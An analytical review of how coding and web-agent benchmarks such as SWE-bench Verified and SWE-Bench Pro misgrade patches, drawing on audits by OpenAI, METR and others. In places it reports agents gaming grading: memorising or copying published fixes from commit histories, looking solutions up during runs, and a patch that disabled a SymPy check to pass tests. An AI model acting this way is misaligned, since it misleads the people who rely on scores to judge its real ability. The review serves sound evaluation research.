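Each task starts from a real issue, usually a bug report, filed with one of 12 open-source Python projects. A developer resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before merging it into the code. The pull request contained the fix, known as the reference patch, and new tests. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but never sees the tests or the reference patch.

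One issue reports that a function called `kernS`, in the algebra library SymPy, crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). Grading an agent's attempt takes four steps:

1. The grader applies the agent's patch to the old code and adds the developer's tests.
2. It runs the tests that failed before the reference patch and passed after it. Here, one of them calls `kernS` on the expression from the issue and checks the result.
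3. It runs a second group of tests that passed both before and after, to see whether the agent has broken anything.
4. A single failure in either group fails the run.

Developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, but the benchmark uses them to judge any fix. The tests may therefore fail a correct patch that works differently from the reference patch. They also miss unusual cases.

### How 93 developers chose the 500 tasks

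The original SWE-bench had 2,294 tasks, and OpenAI found that some were nearly impossible to solve, regardless of the agent's skill. In one issue, someone reports that a function in the library scikit-learn ignores its `copy` setting, and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test requires the function to give a deprecation warning in an exact wording, which the developers had settled in a discussion that the agent cannot see.

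OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and the benchmark's authors screened out flawed tasks. They recruited 93 Python developers and drew 1,699 tasks at random. Three developers independently gave each task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for whether the issue was too vague to work from and one for whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A task was discarded if any developer gave it a 2 or a 3 on either rating.

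The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults, leaving about 540. OpenAI selected 500 of those, keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could and drawing the rest at random. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. Verified contains a larger share of quick fixes, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

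The screening was deliberately strict, but it focused mainly on whether the tests would reject a correct patch, which developers rated on a scale. If they thought the tests would accept a wrong patch, they could only mention it in a free-text box.

### Wrong patches that pass

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks whose tests were too weak. They had GPT-4o write extra tests and ran these on the reference patch and on every agent's patch that had passed the original tests. When an agent's patch behaved differently from the reference patch, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether those original tests were at fault.

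One such task concerns a function in the plotting library seaborn that fits a curve to data points and must handle missing values. The original test only covers data with values missing from both coordinates. A patch from an IBM agent had passed the benchmark, but it stopped with an error on the added test, where values were missing from just one coordinate.

The researchers also found a bug in the software that reads the test results. The software finds each test's name in a log by pattern matching, and when an entry ran over two lines, it could extract part of a description instead of the name. The stored list of tests was wrong for 54% of the Verified tasks, and correcting it exposed more false passes. The table shows both sources of error for Verified and for an older 300-task subset called Lite.

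| | Verified | Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks whose tests were too weak | 26 of 500 (5.2%) | 23 of 300 (7.7%) |
| Wrong patches caught by the added tests | 92 | 170 |
| Wrong patches caught by correcting the log reader | 79 | 64 |
| Wrong patches in all, without double counting | 169 | 176 |
| Leaderboard entries that changed place | 11 of 45 | 18 of 44 |

Together, the two corrections moved scores by about a point, which was enough to change the rankings because the entries were so close. At the top of the Verified leaderboard, Amazon's agent lost seven passes and fell from 55.0% to 53.6%. The runner-up, devlo, lost three and fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, leaving the two tied.

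The 5.2% is a minimum, because the method can expose a weak test only if an agent has already submitted a wrong patch that passes it. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found more false passes without writing any tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, but the researchers ran each project's whole test suite on the passing patches of three agents, and 7.8% of the patches failed.

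They then had a language model write tests to tell each agent's patch apart from the reference, and this worked for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be right, and could not decide on the other 51. One of the patches that was clearly wrong was meant to fix a bug in SymPy, which in a certain mode reported an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. The agent had switched the check off in that mode, so SymPy also stopped rejecting coordinates that were imaginary.

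Wang and colleagues estimate from these results that false passes added about six percentage points to the agents' scores. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies and audits, that this figure assumes the 77 patches were typical of the rest. The 51 undecided cases are perhaps more important, because for two thirds of the differences, people who had the issue, the code and the reference patch could not tell whether the agent had made a mistake.

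The largest estimate comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *UTBoost* that shares an author with it. A model writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the current tests, then writes new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The earlier tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

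The paper's conclusion that one in five "solved" patches is wrong depends on the new tests being fair. The researchers found 53 tasks where their own tests required some peculiarity of the reference patch, and they rewrote those tests. Leaving these tasks out altogether gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%. Even the paper's leading example is debatable. The issue is a request to change how Django passes a database password to another program, and the added test rejects 25 patches because they fail when the password is a number instead of text. A careful engineer would probably handle that case, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't require it. Two of the researchers classified 100 of the rejected patches by type of error, mostly faulty logic and incomplete fixes, but no outside engineer checked whether the rejections were fair.

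### Correct patches that fail

By early 2026 the best score on Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every fault they reported.

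The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of those 82, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular implementation. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions this name, so a working patch that calls the function something else fails before any test runs.

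In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the issue didn't ask for. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three separate bugs in one function, but the task describes only the third. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other problems.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the benchmark as a whole, as Wu and colleagues also point out. If the audit's judgements are right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. The audit did not examine the other 362. That minimum is well above the overall rate of 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain (2025) estimated earlier in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five agents had solved and judged 14 invalid.

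Each of the 82 tasks had passed review in 2024 by three developers, any one of whom could have vetoed it. Engineers are evidently not very good at predicting which correct solutions a test will reject. Examining the tasks that a strong model repeatedly fails is a better way to find such tests, although it will miss faulty tasks that models happen to pass.

### Models that had seen the solutions

If the 82 tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%, and the leading agents would have been close to that limit. But some models were passing tasks they had no fair way to pass. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

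The SWE-bench projects are public, and their code and discussions are often used to train models. To test how much models remembered, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, reference patch and tests, and let it question another model for up to 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail the questioned model produced. A second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

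All three models questioned could reproduce details of some solutions or task descriptions. Given a fragment of one issue, GPT-5.2 wrote out the new condition from the reference patch. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and fix from only its identifier.

This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI doesn't say what share of tasks was affected or how many points this added to the scores. Its conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark goes further than the published examples support. The two faults also make each other worse, because a test that requires an unguessable function name rejects honest solutions but passes a model that remembers the name. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that has since been audited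 too.

### METR's first comparison, in August 2025

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied whether a project would accept an agent's patch, as well as whether the patch resolves the issue. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 tasks from two large open-source projects outside SWE-bench. The tasks had taken the projects' human developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' hidden tests in 38% of its attempts (± 19 percentage points).

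METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches, one per task, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one did not properly do what the issue asked. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four.

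Zero out of four is weak evidence, since it could easily happen even if maintainers would merge two in five such patches. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers and had no measure of how many human patches would have met their standard. Both projects are also unusually strict about tests and documentation. METR designed its next study to deal with most of these problems.

### Four maintainers review 296 patches

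For its study published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. METR took the patches from runs that Epoch AI had already published.

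The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from a model's habits or because they recognised an old human fix. They saw several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

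The reviews differed from ordinary ones in two ways. The projects' automated checks could not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. Both conditions probably favoured the agents. Because the maintainers knew that the patches had passed, the real gap between grading by tests and grading by maintainers could be larger than the measured one.

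The main analysis counts a patch as merged only if it passed SWE-bench's tests and a maintainer accepted it. Patches that failed the tests count as rejected.

### Why 68% is the baseline

METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches to measure how inconsistent the maintainers were. All 47 had already passed a real review and been merged, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

The maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches, but on average they rated the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, so most rejections were probably over small matters on which some maintainers are stricter than others. An agent whose patches were exactly as good as the human ones would also have a merge rate of about 68%, so METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. A rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%.

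METR reports an average gap of 34.9 points between the tests and the maintainers before this adjustment, and 24.2 points after it. The approximate averages behind these gaps follow from the two figures and the baseline:

| Average of the five models | Passed the tests | Merged by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| Relative to the human baseline | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

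The tests' precision, meaning the share of passing patches that maintainers would merge, is about 39% as measured and 58% after the adjustment. METR says in its summary that maintainers would reject "roughly half" of the passing patches, but the adjusted figure based on these averages is closer to four in ten.

METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in this adjustment. It rests on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly lie between about 55% and 81%. With those values, the same calculation gives a gap of 16 to 30 points, so there is clearly a gap, though its size is rather uncertain. The gap also appeared in each project separately, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

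METR also applied a lower standard, counting a patch as good if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models still scored roughly half as high as they did on the unit tests, so disagreements over finishing touches cannot explain most of the gap.

### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers sorted their objections into three groups: the patch did not properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two kinds of objection indicate a false pass in the sense used so far, because a patch that fixes the bug with poorly written code still meets the benchmark's requirements.

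The kinds of failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed, and the maintainers criticised only their quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models in this respect, which a ranking by tests alone would not show.

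The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to functional errors. The study may have missed the projects where such errors are most common. METR had no maintainer from Django or SymPy, which accounted for 76 of the 92 wrong patches that the tests in *UTBoost* caught. Django alone supplies nearly half of the tasks in Verified.

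METR also looked for false fails. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a patch they would accept. Correcting for this hardly changes the results. The figure fits poorly with OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks, but 27 issues is a small sample, so the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR also did not pick these patches at random. The two studies measured different things as well, since a test may be unfair to a correct patch that no agent in METR's sample wrote.

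### Is the gap growing?

After the adjustment, merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. If this difference is real, progress on the benchmark increasingly overstates progress in practice. METR calls the evidence weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Excluding GPT-5, which leaves only models that led the field at their release, reduces the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend is reversed.

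A line fitted to five models is weak evidence, and so are the time horizons that METR calculated from the scores. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when the tests judged the work and 8 minutes when the maintainers did. METR trusts the direction of that difference but warns that most tasks in Verified are too similar in length for precise estimates.

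### A passing test and a merge are different standards

A hidden test checks what the program does on a few chosen inputs. A maintainer has to maintain the code afterwards, so they also consider whether others can read it and whether it will cause problems later. We should therefore expect a gap between the two verdicts even when neither is wrong. METR's 24-point gap includes both test errors and requirements that the tests never covered, so the whole figure is not the tests' error rate.

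Some of those requirements could become tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) takes requests that maintainers made during code review, such as keeping a change compatible with existing uses, and turns them into separate executable checks. Many repairs that passed the functional tests failed these checks. It may be unfair to fail an agent for breaking a rule it was never given, though human contributors also learn of such rules from reviewers and then get the chance to comply.

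Maintainers can also accept patches that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that were supposed to make software faster. The researchers measured the speed of 30 merged ones and found that 18 delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the merged fixes also passed on the old code, so they were little help. A merge is good evidence that a patch is readable and fits the project, but measurement is more reliable than a reviewer's opinion for properties like speed.

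METR claims only that a score of 60% on Verified does not mean that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues without further help. It does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, as the developers who wrote the human patches in the baseline could. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems with quality and conventions.

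That seems right for the complaints about style, which an agent would often fix after a reviewer's comment. It's less convincing for patches that did not resolve the issue, because a user who trusts the passing tests has no reason to ask for another attempt. METR did not test whether a second round would have closed the gap, and it suggests studying the whole process of review and revision next.

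### Maintainers' standards applied to 2026 models

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, was the newest model in METR's study. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, expects such gaps to close quickly, even if they are tenfold, because he thinks capabilities double every three to six months.

The nearest thing to a repeat with newer models is *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers built from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers listed what they would require before merging a patch and marked some requirements as blockers. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted share of the remaining points. Tests check the patch's behaviour, other code checks that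 it stays within its scope, and a model judge assesses style.

Several of the checks address the faults found in SWE-bench. When a correct patch uses a different function name from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests so that the patch doesn't fail on the name alone. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail. Before a task goes into use, its author checks whether a deliberately wrong solution can pass and whether an unusual but correct one can fail. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a later version gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up the solution online.

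In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. One of its failures shows how much this standard differs from a test of behaviour. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, but for warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Although the program prints the same text either way, the maintainer had made this a blocker because the lines would be separated if someone later changed where the function sends its output.

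Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere in the post they apply the figure to grading errors of all kinds. Outsiders can't easily check the figure because the tasks are private. The maintainers wrote the requirements in advance and did not review each model's patches, so a high score predicts that patches would be merged, but no maintainer decided whether to merge them. The post doesn't include a separate score for the behavioural tests, so it is unclear whether the gap METR measured has narrowed with the 2026 models.

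## SWE-Bench Pro: models and engineers audit the same tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that advice on 8 July, after auditing SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks and estimating that about 30% were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. Language models judged the tasks and their tests, not the work of agents, and engineers separately judged many of the same tasks.

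### Requirements written to match the tests

*SWE-Bench Pro* describes how Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark at the data company Scale AI. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects; 731 of the tasks are public and the rest are private. The reference patches average 107 lines of code across four files. Hidden tests grade the agent's patch much as they do in SWE-bench Verified.

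To reduce false fails, people rewrote each task description and added a list of requirements based on the tests. Where necessary, they also listed the names of the functions and classes that the tests call. Reviewers dropped tests that were irrelevant to the description or too broad.

These requirements can reveal too much of the solution. *swe bench pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reports an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from the model Claude. Many requirements described details of the reference patch that the tests never checked. An agent given these details has less to work out, so requirements meant to prevent false fails may have made the tasks less valid.

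### How the audit worked

OpenAI's audit had four steps:

1. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task. It flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as potentially broken.
2. Investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the project's code, which often settles a question that the description leaves open.
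3. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision.
4. In parallel, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the reference patch, and could then consult the filter's analysis. Disagreements went to further review.

| | Agents, with a researcher deciding | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
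| Tasks where low test coverage was the main flaw | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The percentages are shares of all 731 tasks, and OpenAI's estimate of 30% lies between the two totals. A person made the final decision in both audits, so the comparison is between one researcher reading models' reports and five engineers reading the tasks themselves.

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four categories:

| Flaw | Example | Usual effect |
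|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests enforce a detail of the implementation that the description doesn't mention | The test compares printed output with an exact string, so a correct program fails for leaving out the final line break | False fail |
| An underspecified prompt omits a requirement that the agent could not reasonably infer | The prompt says to sort the records, but the tests accept only descending order by a field it never names | False fail |
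| Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature | Users of a forum program should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one | False pass |
| A misleading prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | The description asks for one space and the hidden test expects two | False fail |

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of the line break and the sorting order. The forum task comes from the LessWrong audit, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the case of the two spaces.

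Another case from the LessWrong post fits the categories less neatly. Developers of a project called flipt mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave the same as "is one of", and later fixed it. The benchmark's tests predate the fix. They require the answer "false" to whether 3 is absent from a list that does not contain it, so an agent that follows the description correctly will fail.

### Why the engineers found more

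Low coverage, meaning tests that check too little of what the task description asks for, could explain most of the difference between the engineers' and the agents' totals of broken tasks. The totals differ by 49, and the engineers gave low coverage as the main flaw in about 69 tasks, 39 more than the agents' count of about 30. Some of those 39 may be tasks that both groups called broken for different reasons. An overly strict test produces failed attempts for an investigator to examine, but attempts pass when a test checks too little, so someone has to compare the test with the description to find what is missing.

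The engineers may also have judged some tasks too harshly. OpenAI says that the agents used the surrounding code to tell ordinary ambiguity from a real gap in the instructions, but it lists only the description, the tests and the reference patch as the basis for the engineers' first judgement. An engineer working from those could easily call a task underspecified when an agent could have found the answer in the surrounding code.

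### What the 74% overlap measures

OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgements overlapped with 74% of the flaw categories that the agents' audit had assigned. This figure measures agreement on the type of flaw, although The Decoder presents it as agreement in 74% of cases, which sounds like agreement on whether a task was broken. The engineers could choose several categories for one task, which made an overlap more likely.

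OpenAI doesn't give the raw agreement between the two routes on whether tasks were broken, but the totals put it between 57% and 83%. If all 200 tasks that the agents' route called broken were among the engineers' 249, the routes agreed on 237 of the 286 flagged tasks (83%), and Cohen's kappa would be 0.51. If the overlap was as small as the totals allow, both routes called the same 163 tasks broken and agreed on no others (57%), and kappa would be −0.22. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI has not published the labels for individual tasks, which would show the exact agreement.

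Even close agreement between the engineers and the pipeline would be hard to interpret, because the engineers could read the pipeline's analysis before choosing their labels. Forming their own view before reading it is a sensible precaution, but it helps outsiders only if that first view is recorded and published separately from the final one.

### The 445 tasks that nobody reviewed

The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so the audit measured the filter's precision but not its recall. If a tenth of the other 445 tasks were also broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark.

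The flaws that the filter missed are probably skewed toward lenient tests, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, which likely made it better at finding unfair tests. In the LessWrong audit, which drew its tasks at random, lenient tests were the most common problem. But its author adapted the method from an earlier audit and added a search for overly strict tests only in this one, which may have biased the result toward lenient tests.

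There is also reason to suspect that the count is too high. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 flagged tasks. (The total of 249 is lower presumably because they considered some flaws minor.) Either the filter rarely flagged a sound task, or people who are given suspicious tasks tend to find something wrong with each. Mixing in some unflagged tasks, without telling the engineers which they were, would have helped to separate these explanations and to estimate the filter's recall.

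An unnamed commenter on the LessWrong post reports auditing the whole benchmark and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but the figure excludes tasks that are too easy to pass.

### How a model could score 80.3%

OpenAI says the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%.

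A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if all 144 failures were on tasks that the engineers called broken, the model still passed at least 105 of those 249 tasks. Up to 69 of these passes could be due to low-coverage tests, which let incomplete patches through. The other 36 or more were on tasks whose main flaw should have made correct patches fail. The same calculation with the agents' labels gives at least 56 passes on broken tasks, at least 26 of them on tasks with a flaw other than low coverage.

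A model can therefore pass a task that is labelled "broken". It may happen to use the function name or sorting order that a test requires, especially if it copies the conventions of the surrounding code. It may also have memorized the reference patch or look it up. And some of the labels may be wrong.

Deng and colleagues tried to prevent memorisation by choosing public projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code. This seems to have worked only partly. Ganhotra quotes OpenAI's footnote to its GPT-5.5 score, which says that "labs have noted evidence of memorization", and Anthropic attached a similar note to Claude Opus 4.7's results. Licences also don't stop an agent from finding the fix during a run. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from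 the projects' commit histories. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) describes a review at the coding company Cursor, in which a leading model's score dropped noticeably once the model could no longer reach the published fixes.

The rise from 23.3% also overstates how much the models improved. That was GPT-5's score, but the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page now lists GPT-5 at 41.8%. According to the page, some runs had a limit of 50 turns and a cap on cost, while others had 250 turns and no cap. About a third of the 57-point rise may therefore come from different settings rather than newer models. The best score on that leaderboard in October 2026 was 61.5%, which a model could reach without solving any of the broken tasks.

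Strict tests and bad prompts lower the score, while weak tests and copied fixes raise it. The size of each effect depends on the model, so these findings don't establish whether 80.3% is too high or too low as a measure of ability.

### Datacurve's audit of graded runs

In May 2026 the company Datacurve checked verdicts on individual patches, which comes closer to measuring those effects. Datacurve published the audit to introduce its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a model judge decide whether each patch solved the problem.

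According to the judge, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%. Noqta, a website that covered the audit, reports 789 runs for SWE-Bench Pro and 735 for DeepSWE.

Noqta concludes that the tests misgrade about a third of runs, which is right only if 8.5% and 24% are both shares of all runs. VentureBeat's wording suggests that the tests pass 8.5% of wrong patches and fail 24% of correct ones. The overall error rate would then lie somewhere between the two, and a perfect agent would score 76%. Since a model has scored 80.3%, these rates cannot hold for every model and set-up.

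The 789 runs also come from only 30 tasks, and one unfair test can reject patches from all ten configurations, so the uncertainty is much larger than it would be for 789 independent runs. The judge would also have to be very accurate, because its mistakes are counted as test errors. Datacurve and OpenAI's audit both found that false fails are the more common problem, but Datacurve's comparison with DeepSWE needs confirmation from someone with no commercial interest in either benchmark.

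### The withdrawal and Scale AI's response

OpenAI did not name a replacement. It asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

The audit's timing made some people suspicious. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the audit appeared alongside the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. *双标?!* ("Double standards?!", 2026), a commentary on the Chinese portal Sina, points out that Grok 4.5 had just overtaken OpenAI. OpenAI did have something to gain. In Artificial Analysis's index, Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. When the index switched to DeepSWE, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

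But the LessWrong audit had already reported the same kinds of flaw in February, and anyone can check its examples against the public tasks. OpenAI's motives make it reasonable to want the individual labels, but they are weak evidence that the tasks are sound.

Scale AI does not appear to have answered the audit, and its benchmark page still did not mention it in late October 2026. The LessWrong commenter who had audited the whole set reported the problems to the project and got no reply. The maintainers do make some repairs. In February they removed outdated tests, including some that required the year to be 2025, according to the news on the *SWE-Bench Pro* repository page.

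### How reliable are model auditors?

OpenAI's audit does not show how many flaws a model misses. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues have some evidence on this from their tool, Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA). ABA uses a model to read a task's instructions, environment and grading code, and to report each problem with the file that proves it. In trajectory mode, the model also reads records of agents' runs. ABA found major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and in 14.1% of the coding tasks.

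They compared ABA's findings with lists of flaws that others had compiled. For Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the list came from repairs that its maintainers had proposed without seeing ABA's results. For two scientific benchmarks, it came from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own tool, BenchGuard, looks for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment. The lower figure in each cell counts only exact matches, and the higher one includes partial matches.

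| Benchmark and auditor | Known flaws | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2, ABA | 21 | 67–81% | 58–71% |
| BixBench, ABA | 24 | 63–79% | 50–71% |
| BixBench, BenchGuard | 24 | 54–79% | 39–68% |
| ScienceAgentBench, ABA | 12 | 83–92% | 41–52% |

The precision figures are probably too low, because a finding that is missing from the list may still be a real flaw. When people checked 56 of ABA's major findings by hand, 73% were fully correct and 91% were at least partly correct. Recall is weaker, since on Terminal-Bench 2 the model missed between a fifth and a third of the flaws that maintainers had found on their own. If OpenAI's filter caught 81% of the broken tasks, the 249 that the engineers found would put the total at about 307, or 42% of SWE-Bench Pro.

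ABA's verdicts also depend on whether it sees the agents' runs. Of the major problems it found with the runs, it rated only 53% as major without them, on average across benchmarks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues describe this as support for the cheaper method of auditing without runs, which is a generous reading. An auditor that sees failed runs might blame the task for an agent's weakness, but when people checked 25 such findings on SWE-bench Verified, they fully confirmed 23.

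*AgentSuite*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, applies a similar idea to agents that use tools. Its method, component-based benchmark auditing (COBA), divides each task into the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. It then uses fixed rules and a language model to check whether these parts contradict each other. The airline task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole has this kind of mismatch.

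The paper's public summary says that COBA "closely matches expert human reviewers" and finds problems that people struggle to catch, but gives no rates. A close match could mean that experts confirmed most of what COBA reported, or that COBA found most of what experts had identified independently. ABA's results show that a tool can do much better on one of these than on the other.

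## AgentRewardBench: rules, model judges and experts on 1,302 web runs

AgentRewardBench contains verdicts on the same web agent runs from the benchmarks' own rules, a dozen model judges and human experts. On web tasks, the main earlier study had compared model judges only with the rules.

### Judges scored against WebArena's rules

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, tested whether a model judge could replace the checks that WebArena's builders programmed by hand for each task. For each run of a GPT-4-based agent, they gave the judges the task, the agent's actions and reply, and the last screenshot. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, agreed with the checks on 80.6% of runs. Agreement was highest, at 82.1%, when a smaller model described the screenshot in words and GPT-4 judged from the description.

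These figures are less impressive than they look because the agent passed only about 15% of the tasks. A judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with the rules about 85% of the time.

Even a much higher figure could not have shown which grader was right. When the rules fail a run and the judge passes it, this design counts an error by the judge, whatever the agent did, so a judge that was more accurate than the rules would lose points for it. Pan and colleagues found signs of this when they read 30 disagreements for each judge. For the judges based on GPT-4, they traced about 30% of the disagreements to ambiguity in the task or in its criteria for success. Such cases need a third verdict from someone who looks at the run.

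### Six experts, four agents and twelve judges

AgentRewardBench, which Lù and colleagues released in April 2025, supplies that third verdict. Its 351 tasks come from five benchmarks:

- WebArena (100 tasks), on copies of common kinds of website
- VisualWebArena (100), where the agent has to understand images
- WorkArena++ (100), with office jobs of several steps on the business platform ServiceNow
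- WorkArena (18), with simpler jobs on the same platform
- AssistantBench (33), on the live web

The researchers built four agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3. They did not run the Llama agent on VisualWebArena because Llama 3.3 cannot read images, and two of its WebArena runs kept timing out. That left 1,302 runs. They set 196 aside for development and reported results on the other 1,106.

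Six experts who research web agents labelled the runs. For each run, they recorded whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating actions. They did this before the model judges graded the runs, so the judges' verdicts could not have influenced them. However, the agent's reasoning might have influenced them, because the labelling screen showed it beside each action.

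Two experts agreed on 89.3% of GPT-4o's WebArena runs, the only batch that a second expert also labelled. About 42% of those runs succeeded. If each expert marked about that share as successful, Cohen's kappa was about 0.78.

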